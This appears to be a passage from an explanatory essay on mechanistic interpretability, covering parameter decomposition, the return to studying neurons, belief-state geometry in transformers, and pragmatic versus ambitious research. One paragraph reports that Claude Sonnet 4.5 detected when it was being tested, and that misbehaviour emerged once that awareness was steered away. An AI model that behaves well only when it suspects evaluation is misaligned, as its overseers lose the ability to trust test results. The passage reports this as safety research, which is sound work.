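A layer with two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, a + b and a − b, shows how these aims work. We can split its weights by output, with one component for the sum and one for the difference, or by input, with one component for everything a contributes and one for everything b contributes. Both splits are faithful and equally simple. On the input (2, 2), the outputs are 4 and 0, so the split by output needs only its sum component, while the split by input needs both components. On the input (2, 0), the outputs are 2 and 2, so the split by input needs only the component for a, while the split by output needs both.

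Minimality therefore favours the sum and the difference if the training data consist of inputs like (2, 2) and (3, −3), and the two separate inputs if the data are like (2, 0) and (0, 5). The weights are the same in both cases, so the method's description of the network's mechanisms depends partly on the data. A decomposition that is minimal on film reviews might not be minimal on shuffled ones.

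The approach would still handle several of the anomalies well. Because the components must add up to the original weights, none can be missing, and there is a limit to how finely they can split. A mechanism can span several layers without special treatment. The approach also defines a "feature" as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey concludes that computations are more basic than representations.

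Shai doubted that this was a new foundation and rewrote Sharkey's paragraph with "activation" in place of "parameter". The new version made about as much sense as the original. Sharkey replied that the method was never meant to be a new paradigm and would inevitably resemble the ideas whose problems it tries to solve. Still, the requirement that the parts sum to the weights seems to be a real difference, since an autoencoder can add as many directions as its designers allow.

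Evidence that the method works is still limited. Dan Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms from toy networks in 2025, but Sharkey conceded that year that the methods were neither scalable nor robust enough to show that they resolve the anomalies in practice. The company Goodfire has since applied a newer version, VPD, to the weights of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer active components in the model's neuron layers than there are neurons. Superposition in those layers would lead one to expect more mechanisms than neurons, although the count does not show what any component does.

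### Is there one right way to cut?

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving networks at their joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that this image assumes a network has one natural set of joints. In biology, mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity to someone studying a circuit and a complicated mechanism of ion channels to someone studying the cell, and neither is more truly the mechanism. They want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

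This seems right for the layer that computes a + b and a − b, since both splits are true and each is useful for different inputs. It does not help with rival accounts at the same level, such as the two distributive-law algorithms, because a researcher's purpose does not determine which algorithm a network runs.

Williams and colleagues also clear up part of the confusion over what a feature is. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its content, the thing it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, so the word can refer to a direction in activation space or to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who ask whether features are linear are asking about vehicles, while those who ask whether a model has concepts that no human word expresses are asking about contents.

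### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying parts of the network that the field had given up on, including neurons. A transformer's neurons sit in its MLP blocks, the layers of units that follow each attention operation. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

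In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its founding evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, had seemed to make sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that they would instead pack unrelated things together.

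The most famous example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to be spread across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it in 2019, now thinks it was a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

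Much depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and sees it as orderly growth. But an ingenious researcher can connect almost any two things, and knowing the neuron's history makes a connection easier to find. Cammarata admits that the percentages change with the thresholds and warns against relying on a single score.

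Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use a less flexible test. A neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so they examine what it adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and adds "John" in both cases. By switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

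Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

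The most direct way to address the worry about storytelling is to test what can be predicted from a description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since any description that mentions Colorado is enough to separate passages about Colorado from most other text. In the first of two harder tests, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron fires strongly. In the second, text written to match the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

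Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of Qwen3.6's neuron activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token to begin with, and the 7.8% of activations they kept is a share of those. This figure does not hold in general. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which uses all its neurons, needed 37.9% of them, and the largest needed 21.5%. Although the share fell with size, the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A person explaining one word would therefore have more neurons to consider in a larger model, even if each had a clear job.

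Linsefors suggests how both sides could be partly right. The residual stream has to carry information from every layer, so it needs compression most. Superposition might therefore occur there but not in the neurons. If so, interpretability researchers took a good idea from neuroscience and applied it to the wrong part of the network.

### Predicting a fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues started from a theory instead of the network. The theory, computational mechanics, describes what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. They used it to work out what a transformer's activations should look like before they examined any.

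Suppose a source is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it stays put with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then prints a letter. In state 1 this is A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way. A reader who sees only the letters cannot know the state, but can hold a belief b = (b₁, b₂, b₃) about it and update this belief by Bayes's rule:

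new bⱼ ∝ P(letter | state j) × Σᵢ bᵢ P(i → j)

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. The next letter squeezes the result again, leaving smaller copies inside the copies. After ten letters there are 59,049 possible sequences, and their points trace out a fractal.

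Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of a source of this kind. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the beliefs they had calculated. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and the pattern emerged during training. Someone looking through neurons or autoencoder features one at a time would probably not have identified this shape.

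A good part of this result would follow from good prediction alone. In the source above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 b₁, and B and C follow the same formula with b₂ and b₃. The next-letter probabilities therefore form the same fractal on a smaller scale, and any network that predicts well has to produce them.

A second source separates belief states from next-bit predictions. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. But the first bit matters for predicting the third once the second is known, so the theory treats a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 as different belief states. It gives 36 belief states in all. Shai and colleagues found their geometry too, but only by combining several layers, which makes sense because the last layer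 only has to support the next prediction. Some of the information about the belief state is directly available, since the latest bit enters the vector directly. But the belief state also depends on where in the cycle the sequence is, which the network has to infer.

The original result came from a probe, so it does not show how the network uses these beliefs. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues came closer to a mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). Bayes's rule updates on one letter at a time, whereas attention processes them all at once. By adjusting the equations for this difference, they could predict the pattern of attention and the intermediate shapes in the activations, including how these shapes differ from exact Bayesian beliefs. Paul Riechers and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to sources that no finite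 set of ordinary hidden states can describe, and found that transformers and recurrent networks learned much the same geometry.

All of these tests used artificial sources with known rules. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind English text, so nobody can calculate the corresponding shape for a language model in advance.

### A mechanics of learning

Theory can also begin from training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. Their evidence includes simplified networks with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width that make the equations manageable, and simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data. The upper limit that the learning rate sets on curvature is similar, because it holds for very different networks and gives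 a numerical prediction that experiments could disprove.

This kind of theory describes aggregate properties. It might predict how fast the film-review network's error falls, or how many directions its hidden state will use, without describing how the network handles "superb". It is closer to Ross's explanation of why different neurons fire alike than to an account of one network's mechanism. It could still help explain that mechanism by showing which kinds of mechanism training tends to produce.

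### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

All this work assumes that understanding networks is worth the time it takes. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to doubt that as a general policy, partly because of its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the team found this measure hard to interpret and learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, where the results were often disappointing. For example, it had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

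The Google DeepMind team cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in favour of simple steering. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the model then misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. It also says that a core difficulty in such work is checking that the behaviour really depends on awareness of the test and is not a side effect of the intervention. Checking this requires some account of what the vector does inside the model.

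In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of understanding networks fully. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals very little, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

Gao thinks the ambitious programme can also measure its progress, since every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. In 2022, the best account of indirect object identification involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in models trained from scratch to have few connections, not in the networks people use. Neurons chosen at random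 in these models are also much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team picked out.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than the alternatives. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind accepts understanding as a task in its own right, provided someone tests it, for example by asking researchers to uncover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

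Institutions have been moving towards the pragmatic side. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. The change reflects a judgement about urgency, and it came within weeks of the neuron studies, which suggest that full understanding may be closer than it seemed in 2025.

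### Choosing between the strategies

Bottom-up methods cover more networks, because researchers can apply them to any network whose weights they have, while the theory of belief states requires a source whose rules are known. But describing every part of a system doesn't necessarily explain its behaviour, as the chip with its 3,510 known transistors shows. A neuron's description covers when it fires and what it adds, but not how thousands of such contributions combine into an answer.

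Theories are easier to understand than collections of neuron descriptions. One rule for updating beliefs generates all 59,049 points of the fractal, and anyone who knows Bayes's rule can follow it. Describing each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in 15 words would take nearly seven million words, and the reader would still need some idea of how to organise the descriptions.

Methods with an implicit theory, such as sparse autoencoders, often carry a greater risk of imposing structure on a network than theory-first work does. Shai and colleagues stated their assumptions at the start, and the activations could have failed to match their predictions. But a theory narrows the search, and people who look only for belief states will miss whatever else the network does. A linear map fitted to enough dimensions can produce some resemblance by chance, so this work also needs controls such as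 untrained networks.

Predictions made in advance are the best protection for either strategy, and both have produced them. The belief-state theory predicted a shape before anyone trained the network. The neuron descriptions led to new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a vast collection. The research on film reviews used both strategies, since dynamical systems theory led to the line attractor, while only a search of the vocabulary revealed the effect of "not".
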